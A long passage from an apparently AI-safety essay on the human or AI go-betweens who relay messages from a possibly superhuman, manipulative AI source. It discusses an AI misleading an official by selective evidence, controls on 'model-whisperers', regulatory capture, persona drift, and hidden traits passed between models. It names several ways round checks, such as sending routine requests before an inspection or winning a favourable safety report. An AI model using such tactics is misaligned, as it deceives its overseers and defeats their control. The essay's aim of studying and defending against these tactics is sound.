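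Several sources support the accusation. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away, a think tank's graphs show that his foreign policy advice was bad, and constituents have sent angry emails demanding things he told her to ignore. The AI contributed to all of this. When she asks it for evidence against the accusation, it gives her the weakest evidence.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much her conclusion depends on her trust in the AI. Suppose she starts with a 1% chance that the adviser is disloyal. Based on the AI's record, she believes it would flag a disloyal adviser 90% of the time and a loyal one 1% of the time. After one warning, she should put the chance at about 48%. If a second source with an equally good record says the same, and she thinks it is independent, the chance rises to about 99%. If the second source got its information from the AI, the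 chance should stay at about 48%. Her only mistakes are about whether the AI would lie in this case and where the second report came from. Her logic is sound, and she hasn't been swayed by clever phrasing.

Barnes described people who trust an assistant because it is right about everyday matters. Rushing adds that an official who checks everything works more slowly than a rival who doesn't, so competition favours people who defer to the AI. The AI may also summarise the documents that would have corrected the official. It can mislead her without lying much, by emphasising some evidence and leaving out the rest.

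Officials already pass on AI errors even when nobody is trying to deceive them. A reader of Rushing's post pointed to British police who banned Israeli fans from a football match. An AI had made up part of the police's evidence, an earlier visit by the team.

A commenter objected that governments have long dealt with advisers like this. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, yet democracies have survived. The commenter tentatively expected AI advisers to cause similar trouble, unless decision makers could no longer understand the issues even with help from advisers who disagreed with each other.

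Rushing replied that human advisers have been tolerable because each could influence only a few decision makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves. For instance, they asked what the adviser stood to gain and talked to people who disagreed. An AI could advise the whole government at once and do much of this thinking for them. The commenter then agreed that the temptation to defer to such capable AIs would be strong, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it.

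They ended up fairly close, and they still disagreed partly because they had AIs of different capability in mind. For a human go-between, the objection is reassuring only as long as she can get a second opinion that she understands. She could get one if the source were slightly better than human experts. If the source were superhuman, she might have to judge its honesty mainly by its record, and it could keep that record perfect until it had more to gain from lying.

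### Whisperers in pairs

A developer could instead assume that some go-betweens will be persuaded, and limit the damage. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* proposes that AI companies appoint "model-whisperers", the only people who may talk to a newly trained model. The proposal is meant for models that are mildly superhuman at persuasion and need time to win someone over.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
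|---|---|---|
| Whisperers can't write code, change access permissions or move to other jobs in the company | A persuaded whisperer frees or alters the model | Colleagues may act on what the whisperer tells them |
| They work in pairs with very different backgrounds | An appeal that suits one kind of person | Arguments that work on most people |
| They can't talk to each other directly, and one approves each answer before the other sees it | A persuaded whisperer wins over the partner, or a bad message reaches both | The approver reads everything |
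| Less than one message every four minutes, and an hour's break after each hour | Influence that builds up quickly | Long messages and months of contact |
| A weaker model rewords the answers | Charm and carefully chosen wording | False or one-sided facts |
| The model keeps no memory of the whisperers | Appeals based on earlier sessions, and long-running exchanges of favours | Whatever the model can infer within a session |
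| The company screens whisperers for psychological health, and again every three months | Existing vulnerability and gradual change | A healthy person whom the model sincerely convinces |

The ban on other access is the strongest of these rules because it still works after the model has completely won someone over. A whisperer who wants to set the model free can't do it directly. But the company presumably employs whisperers to learn whether the model is safe. If their report decides whether it goes on sale, a persuaded whisperer can release it by writing a favourable report. Giving the report little weight reduces the harm whisperers can do, but also how much they protect people.

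The speed limit would be stronger with a limit on message length. At one message every four minutes, a whisperer could read up to 15 messages in an hour, or about 4,400 words if each had 294 words, like the AI's messages in the persuasion experiments. A typical conversation in those experiments had six replies, or fewer than 1,800 words, and that was enough to shift opinions. Rewording the messages doesn't solve this, because a paraphrase would keep most of the claims, and the number of claims seems to matter more than the style.

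*Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* also assumes that a persuaded person can't persuade the next person in the same way. The seeds on Reddit give some reason to doubt this. The people who spread them didn't need to become more persuasive, since they only had to copy a text that brought out a similar persona for somebody else. The proposal mentions information that a person feels compelled to share, but treats it as an edge case. A company could at least stop whisperers from taking transcripts out of the room. It would also have to account for changes in the model during a session (see "AI models that change over long conversations or through another model's output").

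Under all these rules, the company that wants to sell the model still pays the whisperers, and the screening tests their commitment to its mission. An outside body could choose and pay them instead, as with Gujarat's auditors. Commitment to the mission might discourage whisperers from reporting bad news, so the outside body could also screen for willingness to report it.

After release, the proposal relies on someone who can restore the previous model in under a minute. That would help if the danger became obvious quickly. But the return of GPT-4o suggests that users who have grown attached to a model may force the company to bring it back.

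Nobody has easy access to a superhuman persuader to test these rules on. The proposal suggests training a strong model to steer a weaker one that stands in for the humans, but says the strong model would probably find odd inputs that fool the weaker model and tell us little about people. Developers could learn more from human readers and today's models. They could have some whisperers assess a persuasive AI alone and others in pairs, over several months, and compare how far each group's opinions and reports shift.

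## Bank supervisors who come to identify with banks

Rules like those for the whisperers mainly limit what a go-between hears and how fast she hears it. They offer less protection when she spends years in ordinary meetings with the people she oversees and gradually comes to see things their way. This can happen without a bribe, and she may be unable to name an argument that convinced her. Bank regulation offers several possible examples.

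In 1992, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, claiming that the late fees on her credit card broke California law. During the case, the main regulator of national banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. This meant that, under federal law, Citibank had to obey only the rules of South Dakota, where it had based its credit card business because those rules were favourable. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes this as one of many occasions in the two decades before the 2007–2009 financial crisis when American agencies gave banks what they wanted.

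Some regulators may have hoped for a job at a bank, which would be a delayed side payment of the kind Tirole described. But Kwak, a law professor, thinks many could have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. He attributes this belief to *cultural capture*, in which an industry influences its regulators through shared and mostly unspoken ideas about the world, and so gets decisions it might otherwise have obtained with a bribe.

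### Belonging, prestige and cookies

People tend to trust members of their own group, even when the group was formed at random. In an experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of other platoons. Bankers and their regulators have more in common than a random assignment, because people often move between the two jobs. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

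Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a financial institution by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he mistook for one of the bureau's staff. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the institution's usual regulator.

People also defer to those they admire, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the subject. Kwak mentions a culture where people listen more to great turtle hunters on other matters too. Bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists. When regulators had to decide how much capital banks should hold, the old rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The alternative was statistical models that regulators might not understand but that leading economists supported. Trusting the economists was a fairly sensible way to choose,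 and it also let regulators feel up to date.

Relationships also matter, because it is harder to act against someone you will meet again next week. After a meeting with officials at the US Treasury, the blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that he had left with more sympathy for them and had been "corrupted, a little", though the only material benefit at such meetings was cookies. Consumer groups could build relationships with regulators too, but they rarely have the staff to visit month after month. In early 2011, the head of the agency that regulates derivatives said that large institutions and corporations probably accounted for over 90% of 475 recent meetings.

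These influences don't always favour industry. People who join the Environmental Protection Agency usually want to protect the environment, and Kwak suggests that this makes them less likely to side with polluters. Before 2010, no American bank regulator had consumer protection as its main job, so few people joined one to protect consumers.

### Capture or honest conviction

Kwak doesn't claim that cultural capture was the main reason for deregulation. The arguments for free markets were plausible, many academics made them, and voters elected presidents who agreed. He writes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided a policy, because people always have several possible reasons for believing something. Researchers can separate these reasons in a laboratory experiment, but they can rarely do so when studying a regulator's career.

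Two years later, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) completely conceded this problem but offered what he considered conclusive evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had investigated the investment bank Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment called Abacus. James Kidney, an SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives and warned colleagues not to "adopt the thinking of those sponsoring these structures". The head of the team wrote an email about "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak read this as sympathy for people the team saw as like themselves.

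The email is good evidence that the sympathy existed, but weaker evidence that it decided the case, because the SEC might have lost the broader case Kidney wanted to bring. Kwak says he can't judge whether it would have.

If cultural capture occurs, rewards for honesty probably won't prevent it. Kwak points out that a regulator who sides with an industry for money would switch sides for a better offer, while one who has adopted the industry's outlook would not. Similarly, an intermediary who shares the source's outlook sees nothing to warn about, so she doesn't think to claim a reward for warnings.

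### What 254 Dutch supervisors reported

In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, a 2014 working paper from De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, Veltrop and de Haan tried to measure directly how much supervisors identify with the financial sector. They sent an anonymous survey to everyone who supervised financial firms at the central bank or at the AFM, the Dutch financial conduct authority, and analysed 254 responses. On average, respondents had worked in the financial sector for 4.9 years and then as supervisors for about six.

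The supervisors rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with six statements, such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". The average was 3.2, so a typical supervisor leaned towards disagreeing. Four similar statements measured how strongly they identified with being a supervisor. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't ask managers about each person's work, so they asked the supervisors to rate their own performance as their boss would. The supervisors gave themselves an average of 6.1 out of 7.

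With other factors held constant, supervisors who had spent ten more years in finance scored 0.28 points higher on identification with the industry. Veltrop and de Haan's regression implies that ten more years as a supervisor were associated with a score 0.25 points higher, although they write that time spent supervising made no difference. This evidence is fairly weak, since the simple correlation just misses statistical significance. The best predictor was how strongly people identified with their own employer, perhaps because some people identify readily with any group they deal with.

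Supervisors' identification with the financial sector had almost no correlation with their performance (−0.05). After the researchers controlled for other factors, including how strongly supervisors identified with their employer and profession, each additional point of identification with the financial sector was associated with performance scores that were modestly lower, by about 0.12 points.

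The link between identifying with the financial sector and performing worse depended on how strongly supervisors identified with their own profession. The estimates imply that, for those who identified weakly with it (one standard deviation below average), each additional point of identification with the financial sector went with performance about a quarter of a point lower, while for those who identified strongly there was almost no difference. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend courses and professional associations to strengthen supervisors' professional identity. This might not make supervisors identify less with finance, since those who identified strongly with supervising also tended to identify with finance, but at best it would stop that identification from affecting their work.

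A survey taken at one time can show that these things go together, but not much about why. The years in finance came first, so the supervisors' present feelings can't have caused them, but people who already admired the industry may have stayed in it longer. Supervisors who were doing badly may have begun to think of themselves as future bankers. Veltrop and de Haan reasonably argue that a general habit of giving favourable answers couldn't produce the result about professional identity, but this doesn't show what causes what.

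They also used years in finance to isolate the effect of identification on performance. This works only if those years affect performance through identification alone, which is hard to believe when agencies hire people from the industry for their expertise.

The study did not measure how lenient the supervisors were. A supervisor who is too easy on banks may sincerely think her boss is pleased with her, and she will be right if the boss shares her outlook. An agency could learn more by assigning new supervisors to banks at random, following them for several years, and having outsiders who don't know them grade their decisions.

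### What rotation gains and loses

The usual remedy is to move supervisors to a different post before they become attached to the people they oversee, but the Dutch figures suggest the benefit could be small. Even if supervising causes people to identify with finance, someone who left after three years instead of ten would score only about 0.17 points lower on the seven-point scale. Moving supervisors between banks might not lower their scores at all, since they would still be dealing with bankers. It might weaken their attachment to a particular bank, but Veltrop and de Haan didn't measure that. They also cite a review suggesting that term limits may make supervisors more lenient, because people who will soon need another job care more about their reputation in the industry.

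Rotation also has costs, and some of them can be measured in the American diplomatic service. In *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, Malis (2021) studied US ambassadors from 1960 to 2014, using the usual three-year term to predict when they would change. An ambassador who arrived three years ago is likely to leave this year, whatever is happening between the two countries. Simply comparing years with and without a change could be misleading, because governments sometimes withdraw an ambassador when they expect trouble.

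He estimated that a change of ambassador raised the chance of a militarised dispute with the host country that year by 2.2 percentage points, though the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 4.4 points. In years without a change, such disputes, which include threats and displays of force, began in about 1% of cases. US exports to the country fell by about 10% in the year of the change, or roughly 3% a year if spread over a three-year term.

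Lost expertise may not explain all of this. Half of the vacancies lasted longer than about 100 days, and acting officials often have less influence in Washington. A bank regulator could avoid the gap by having the new supervisor start before the old one leaves. But newcomers would still have to learn how their bank works, and Malis's figures don't show how much supervision would suffer while they did.

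Rotating intermediaries would be less useful with a superhuman source, because the source stays when an intermediary leaves. By the time the eleventh intermediary starts, the source has practised on ten people, and she has only their notes, which reflect whatever it led them to believe.

### When some sympathy helps

Malis thinks replacing an ambassador does harm partly because ambassadors are sympathetic to their host countries. Among the officials who shape policy towards a country, the ambassador usually cares most about good relations with it. After militants bombed the USS Cole in Yemen in 2000, the American ambassador, Barbara Bodine, insisted on a small FBI presence and eventually barred the chief investigator from entering the country. A critic could call this capture, but Bodine considered it her job to protect relations with Yemen, on which later American work there would depend.

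*Delegated Diplomacy* (Lindsey 2023) argues that governments should want ambassadors with some sympathy for the other side, because hosts tell such ambassadors more and believe more of what they say. In Lindsey's formal model, a leader always does best with an ambassador somewhat biased towards the host country.

The same reasoning could apply to a bank. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank discovers a loss nobody else knows about. If it hides the loss, there is a 40% chance that someone will find out later, which would cost the bank 15, so hiding costs 6 on average. A strict supervisor would respond to a confession with measures that cost the bank 10, so the bank stays quiet. A more sympathetic supervisor would impose measures that cost 5, so the bank tells her. A supervisor with unlimited sympathy would also hear about the loss, but would do nothing. The public does best with a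 supervisor who is just sympathetic enough that the bank confesses. A strict supervisor could do equally well if the law capped the cost of confessing a loss at 5 and banks trusted the law.

The historical evidence for Lindsey's argument is suggestive. During the First World War, officials in London confided in the American ambassador, Walter Hines Page, known for his love of Britain. His colleague in Berlin, James Gerard, repeated Washington's positions and became irrelevant. But Britain and Germany differed in many other ways, and a reviewer for The Foreign Service Journal (2023) found none of the case studies particularly convincing. In a more favourable review, *Review Essay 516*, the former American diplomat Spokojny (2023) notes that the statistics show only that leaders tend to choose sympathetic ambassadors, and can't be used to test whether such ambassadors do better.

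Sympathy can also go too far. David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador in Washington, was so close to President Kennedy that he regularly withheld vital information from his own government during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Spokojny points out that Lindsey's model assumes ambassadors are useful only for communication, and that reporting home might call for someone who fully shares the government's aims. Reporting is most of the job for an intermediary that decides what people hear from a superhuman source. People could split the work between a sympathetic envoy who talks to the source and a reviewer who never does. The reviewer would still depend on what the envoy brought back, though a full transcript would help.

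### Which influences need human feelings

An AI intermediary wouldn't want treats such as cookies. If it also had no wish to be liked or to avoid awkward meetings, relationships and the pleasure of belonging to a group would influence it much less. Developers would have to check that training hadn't given it similar wishes.

Using an AI instead of a person would only partly remove the influence of prestige. People imitate those they admire partly to gain standing, which an AI may not care about. But copying whoever seems most successful is also a sensible way to learn about things one can't judge, and any mind that learns from others might do it.

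A mind without social needs could also be misled by hearing mostly from one side. Suppose banks and consumers each have 20 equally good arguments about late fees, and an AI hears 18 from the banks and two from consumers. If it weighs each argument fairly but ignores the missing ones, it will side with the banks. It could correct for this by looking for the 18 consumer arguments it missed. If the arguments came from a superhuman mind, there might be nobody else who could supply the missing ones.

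An intermediary's assigned job can have a similar effect. Malis quotes a saying from public administration, "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials tend to take positions that suit their posts. An AI trained to keep communication with a source running smoothly would have a reason to overlook problems, even if it never came to like the source.

Such a bias matters more when nobody can check the work. Malis and Thrall (2025) argue that officials' own preferences influence policy most where their leaders find oversight most costly. Overseeing an intermediary for a superhuman source would be very costly, because the overseers would need to understand what the source had said. (Developers can at least freeze or reset an AI, as "AI models that change over long conversations or through another model's output" discusses.)

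### Why a superhuman source would have so much prestige

Some of the bankers' prestige had little to do with whether they were right about regulation. But a superhuman source could earn its prestige by being right, like the AI whose good record let it mislead the politician in Rushing's example. An intermediary who always deferred to such a source when they disagreed would make far fewer mistakes than one who never did, and her colleagues would find it hard to criticise her.

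Her standing would also depend on the source. Kwak thought that some of Kidney's colleagues wanted to feel part of a sophisticated club, even if they didn't want jobs on Wall Street. The people who talk to the most capable mind in existence would belong to one of the most exclusive clubs, and she might lose her place in it if she reported that the mind was manipulative.

Intermediaries might be somewhat less likely to identify with a digital mind because they don't share a background with it, such as having gone to the same law school. But a digital mind could choose how to present itself, and ChatGPT's followers became devoted to it without any shared background.

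Bank regulators could listen to critics who had prestige of their own. In 2005, Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Federal Reserve's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and policy didn't change. A human critic of a superhuman source would start with much less standing than Rajan had.

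Kwak suggests that agencies could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, so that regulators have to defend it with evidence. People could also hide where messages came from by mixing the source's messages with human ones on the same subjects and asking the intermediary to judge them all without names. If she judged the source's messages more favourably when she saw the names, prestige would be the likely reason. But the test works only if she can't recognise the source's messages by their quality.

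## AI models that change over long conversations or through another model's output

If an AI intermediary changes, its developer can in a sense undo the change by returning to a stored copy, which isn't possible with a human intermediary such as a bank supervisor who has been changed by dealing with bankers. How much this helps depends on where the change happened.

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers it learns in training. Once training stops, they stay the same however long a conversation lasts. The model's behaviour can still shift during a conversation, because it processes all the earlier text each time it writes a reply. Starting a new conversation removes that text. But if further training changes the weights, the change persists in every later conversation and every copy of the new version.

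Researchers call a model's shift away from its assigned character *persona drift*. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested cause is that the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model attends to.

### Finding the Assistant Axis

Chatbot developers train a model to play the character of a helpful and honest assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure how far a model has moved from this character. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

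As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable traits. The researchers found a direction for the assistant character in four steps:

1. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role to a fixed set of questions.
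2. They kept the answers in which the model really played the role, and averaged the activations for each role.
3. They averaged the activations when the model answered the same questions as its usual self.
4. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the average for the usual self.

The resulting direction is called the Assistant Axis, and replies that score high on it resemble the model's usual character. Roles such as bard and ghost score low, while reviewer, evaluator and interpreter are near the assistant end. This is mildly good news, because an intermediary's job is close to the character these models already have.

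Lu and colleagues tested whether the direction affects behaviour by pushing the models' activations away from the assistant end. The models became more likely to claim to be a person or some other being. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical prose, somewhat like that of the personas that ChatGPT users campaigned for.

### Which conversations move a model

The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models being tested stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when a user described emotional troubles or pressed them about AI consciousness. An intermediary could hardly avoid discussing AI consciousness if its source were a digital mind with views about its own experience and rights.

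"Drift" may be a misleading word for this, because the models seemed to respond mainly to what they had just read. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal stock tips, and a series of ordinary practical questions brought it back to its usual range. So a source could send a few routine requests before an inspection, and the inspector would find nothing unusual.

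Moving away from the assistant end made harmful answers more likely, though the link was only moderate (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both are about equally far from the assistant. In a case resembling those on Reddit, a simulated user mentioned that relatives were worried about him, and Qwen replied that he was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

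None of this measures whose interests a model serves. An intermediary could stay calm, methodical and close to the assistant end of the axis while passing on every manipulative message.

### What limiting the activations achieved

Lu and colleagues also tried *activation capping*, which stops a model's score from falling below a chosen threshold. At each layer where they applied it, they changed the activations h as follows:

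h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the score along it and τ is the threshold. If the threshold is 10 and v has length 1, a score of 7 rises to 10 and a score of 12 stays the same.

The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with prompts designed to get harmful answers by giving the model a wicked character to play. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the conversation with the worried relatives, the capped model answered with suitable caution.

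The result is encouraging, but these prompts had originally worked 65% to 88% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave them working in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts. The researchers also used the same tests to choose the best of many settings, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is. They used simulated users, and none of their models was among the most capable or wrote out its reasoning before answering. Their tests don't show whether capping would help a model judge somebody else's arguments.

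### Longer sessions and other models

An intermediary that works all day would run for much longer than fifteen turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and checked them up to 1,500 steps in. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one barely at all. The changes were mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves.

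Many systems save space by replacing a long conversation history with a summary, but this didn't reliably undo the drift. A short reminder exchange of about 78 tokens (words or parts of words) moved every model's tone back towards normal. A developer could easily add such a reminder, but it may do nothing to correct a mistaken belief.

An intermediary for a digital mind would also talk to another model, which may have habits of its own. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They first paired each model with a copy of itself and used a numerical measure of the text to record where its replies ended up. Then they paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner's usual endpoint, where 0 means it didn't move and 1 means it reached that endpoint.

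Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. On average, the two debaters' final replies were 23.6% closer together than if each had debated a copy of itself. Positions didn't always change along with style. Grok 4.1 supported its side strongly throughout, while a GPT model instructed to oppose a proposal became more favourable to it.

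Copies of one model can also push each other into strange behavior. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's finding that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk, over 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies with a slightly stronger version of what it has just read. An intermediary built from the same model as its source might drift in the same way, even if neither had bad intentions.

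Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, looked more directly at changes of opinion. Two copies of a model started on opposite sides of a choice and argued for ten rounds. Across many conversations, the researchers could predict the level of agreement fairly well from just two numbers, *b*, the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees in the next round, and *a*, the chance that an agreeing pair stops agreeing:

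chance of agreement after t rounds = b/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^t)

With invented values of 10% for *b* and 2% for *a*, the chance of agreement is 27% after three rounds, 60% after ten and 82% after thirty. Long contact can therefore produce agreement even if no single round is very persuasive. The formula doesn't show which copy gave way or whether it had good reason to.

Simhi and colleagues found that after a model adopted its partner's answer, its activations still differed for several rounds from those of models that had agreed from the start. An inspector could not reliably use this delay to catch a change of mind early in a single conversation, because the internal measure reversed direction in more than half of the rounds. The measure was informative only when averaged over many conversations.

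### How a list of numbers can carry a preference

Developers often train one model on text written by another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits the text never mentions, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the central experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, asked it to continue short lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. The "student" started as the same model without the instruction about cats. They trained it on about 25,800 of the remaining lists, then asked it to name its favourite animal.

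How often the student named the cat depended heavily on the training method. It did so 3% of the time when the researchers let training change all its weights, and 87% of the time when they used a very small adapter, an add-on that restricts how the weights can change.

Feng and colleagues found that full training, which can change all of a model's weights, can also transmit the preference, but needs far more data than training with adapters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found the effect with full training, in a small model called Pythia-160M. Both results are evidence against the earlier conclusion of Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect depends on adapters (LoRA is the usual kind) and disappears with full training.

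However, Nief and colleagues showed that the preference can be hard to find. They trained a student model on numbers generated by a model that preferred wolves, and included an instruction telling the student it was ChatGPT. With that instruction, up to 97.9% of the student's answers about animals mentioned wolves. Without any instruction, about 13% did, against a baseline of 8.9%. Inspectors could easily miss a trait like this if they tested an intermediary under different instructions from those used in training.

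### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect. As Tang and colleagues describe it, if a teacher model and a student model start from the same weights, under suitable conditions training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. If the training step is small enough, the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

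A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Suppose its output for some prompt is 2a + b. A rise of 0.01 in *a* gives the teacher its trait and raises its output by 0.02. Training the student to match the teacher adjusts each of the student's weights in proportion to its effect on the output, so *a* and *b* both rise, *a* by twice as much as *b*.

If the output is instead *b* − 2*a*, the teacher's output falls by 0.02, and the student has to lower its own output, partly by raising *a*. In both cases the student's *a* moves in the same direction as the teacher's, even though the prompt had nothing to do with the trait.

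The general argument is similar if training minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let d be the teacher's small change in weights, and let the matrix J record how each weight affects each output. The student's first step is proportional to JᵀJd, so its dot product with d is proportional to |Jd|², which can't be negative.

The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. For example, if the teacher's output is 2a + b and the student's is b − 2a, the student lowers *a* to match a rise in the teacher's output. The theorem also doesn't show how far the student moves, and real training takes many steps, usually on finished text.

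In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) studied a small student network that learned to recognise handwritten digits although it had trained only on random noise. Whether this worked depended on how far the student's and teacher's weights had drifted apart, and little on the teacher's accuracy.

### Whether a different base model protects the student

Several experiments suggest that a student model mostly fails to pick up a teacher model's traits from unrelated output when the two come from different base models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained students on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that was good at counting letters. A student built on the teacher's base model got better at counting letters, though it remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for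 a student whose teacher had no special skill.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" mostly shifts a model's activations in a single direction, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar shift. Other models represent the same ideas in other directions. Shifting OLMo's activations towards a trait made it worse at predicting number lists that Qwen had written under the same trait.

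Tang and colleagues nevertheless found some transmission between different models. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers.

| What the teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
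| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using a different base model therefore seems to reduce the risk considerably without removing it. The typical gain between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was tiny, but the largest was 61 points. Most of these models were very small. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

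Shared ancestry may matter less when the teacher grades the student's writing word by word. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues trained students on the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In one pairing, almost none of the preference passed once the researchers removed animal names from the words the student learned from, so this transmission may have depended on words an inspector could recognise.

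### An intermediary built from its source

Because of the capability gap, a developer who needs an intermediary that can follow superhuman messages may be tempted to adapt a copy of the source or train a smaller model on its answers. Either way, the source and the intermediary could share a starting point or much of their training text, and the source's preferences might pass to the intermediary even if no sentence looks suspicious.

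Reading the training text wouldn't necessarily reveal this. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% survived in OLMo. The part that survived didn't depend on a message hidden in any particular list.

Keeping each update small may even strengthen hidden traits. Feng and colleagues expected penalties for moving far from the original weights to suppress these traits, but found the opposite. They suggest that the penalties favour simple solutions, and that a general love of cats may be a simpler way to reproduce the numbers than thousands of separate adjustments.

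An intermediary with frozen weights can read the source's messages without this kind of learning. The risk arises when someone trains it on an archive of those messages, perhaps only to improve its summaries. On present evidence, a developer would do better to start from a model unrelated to the source and train it on text from humans and other systems, even if the result is somewhat less capable.

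Nearly all these experiments concern harmless preferences, and none tested whether a student learns to let its teacher's messages through. Blank and colleagues found a possible way to estimate the risk in advance. They tested preferences for 16 animals, and those that passed to students were mostly those that a single direction in the activations could produce. For four animals, the direction had no effect and the students didn't learn the preference. A developer could look for a direction that makes the intermediary trust a named source. If there is one, training the intermediary on that source's text is presumably more dangerous.

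### Thirty-six small changes

Most developers will want to update an intermediary, and will check each version before releasing it. Suppose a filter misses 50 out of 1,000 manipulative test messages. Its developer updates it every month, and reviewers approve each version if it misses at most 2% more messages than the previous version did, so the first update can miss up to 51.

| Review | Misses allowed per 1,000 | Change from the previous version | Change from the original |
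|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 2% | 2% |
| 12 | 63 | 2% | 27% |
| 24 | 80 | 2% | 61% |
| 36 | 102 | 2% | 104% |

After three years, the filter can miss twice as many messages as it did at the start (1.02³⁶ is about 2.04), even though every version passed its review. The reviewers would see the change if they tested each new version against a frozen copy of the original. If they capped the total increase in misses at 10%, they would reject the fifth update.

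*SPASM* (2026) measures drift within conversations in the same way. It records a simulated character's answers to fixed questions at the start, then compares each later set of answers with the first set rather than the one before it.

Comparing the current version with the original also takes fewer test messages than detecting each small step. If the two versions' mistakes are independent, 1,000 messages are enough to clearly show the error rate doubling from 5% to 10%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% at three sigma would take about 36,000. Giving both versions the same messages would reduce that number, because they would probably miss many of the same ones.

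A reference copy can also help people examine the internals of the new version. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified hidden traits by comparing the change in a student model's weights with directions for particular words in its base model. This worked without access to the training data, but it requires a saved copy of the base model.

### What fresh copies forget

The simplest remedy for change within a conversation is to start a new one. In the example of the two debaters, restarting every three rounds would keep the chance of agreement at or below 27%, compared with 82% after thirty rounds without a restart.

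But every fresh copy is the same, so a source that has won over one copy can expect the same messages to work about as often on the next. The source also keeps what it learned from earlier copies, as it does when human intermediaries are rotated.

Forgetting also hides patterns that only emerge over many messages. In the earlier example of an attacker who sends the more persuasive of two drafts, even an equally capable filter needed about 29 messages to notice. A copy that restarts after every ten would never see that many. Each copy could score how strongly a message pushes towards a conclusion, and ordinary software could add up the scores across restarts. This would carry over much less of the source's influence than a written summary, though the scores would be only as reliable as the copies that gave them.

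### Telling drift from improvement

Freezing a filter's weights prevents training from changing it, but the source of the messages may keep changing. Suppose the source has invented new tactics since the developer froze the original filter, and the developer has trained an updated filter to recognise them. The hypothetical figures below show the share of manipulative messages each version misses.

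| Version | Old tactics | New tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen original | 5% | 20% |
| Updated filter | 8% | 8% |

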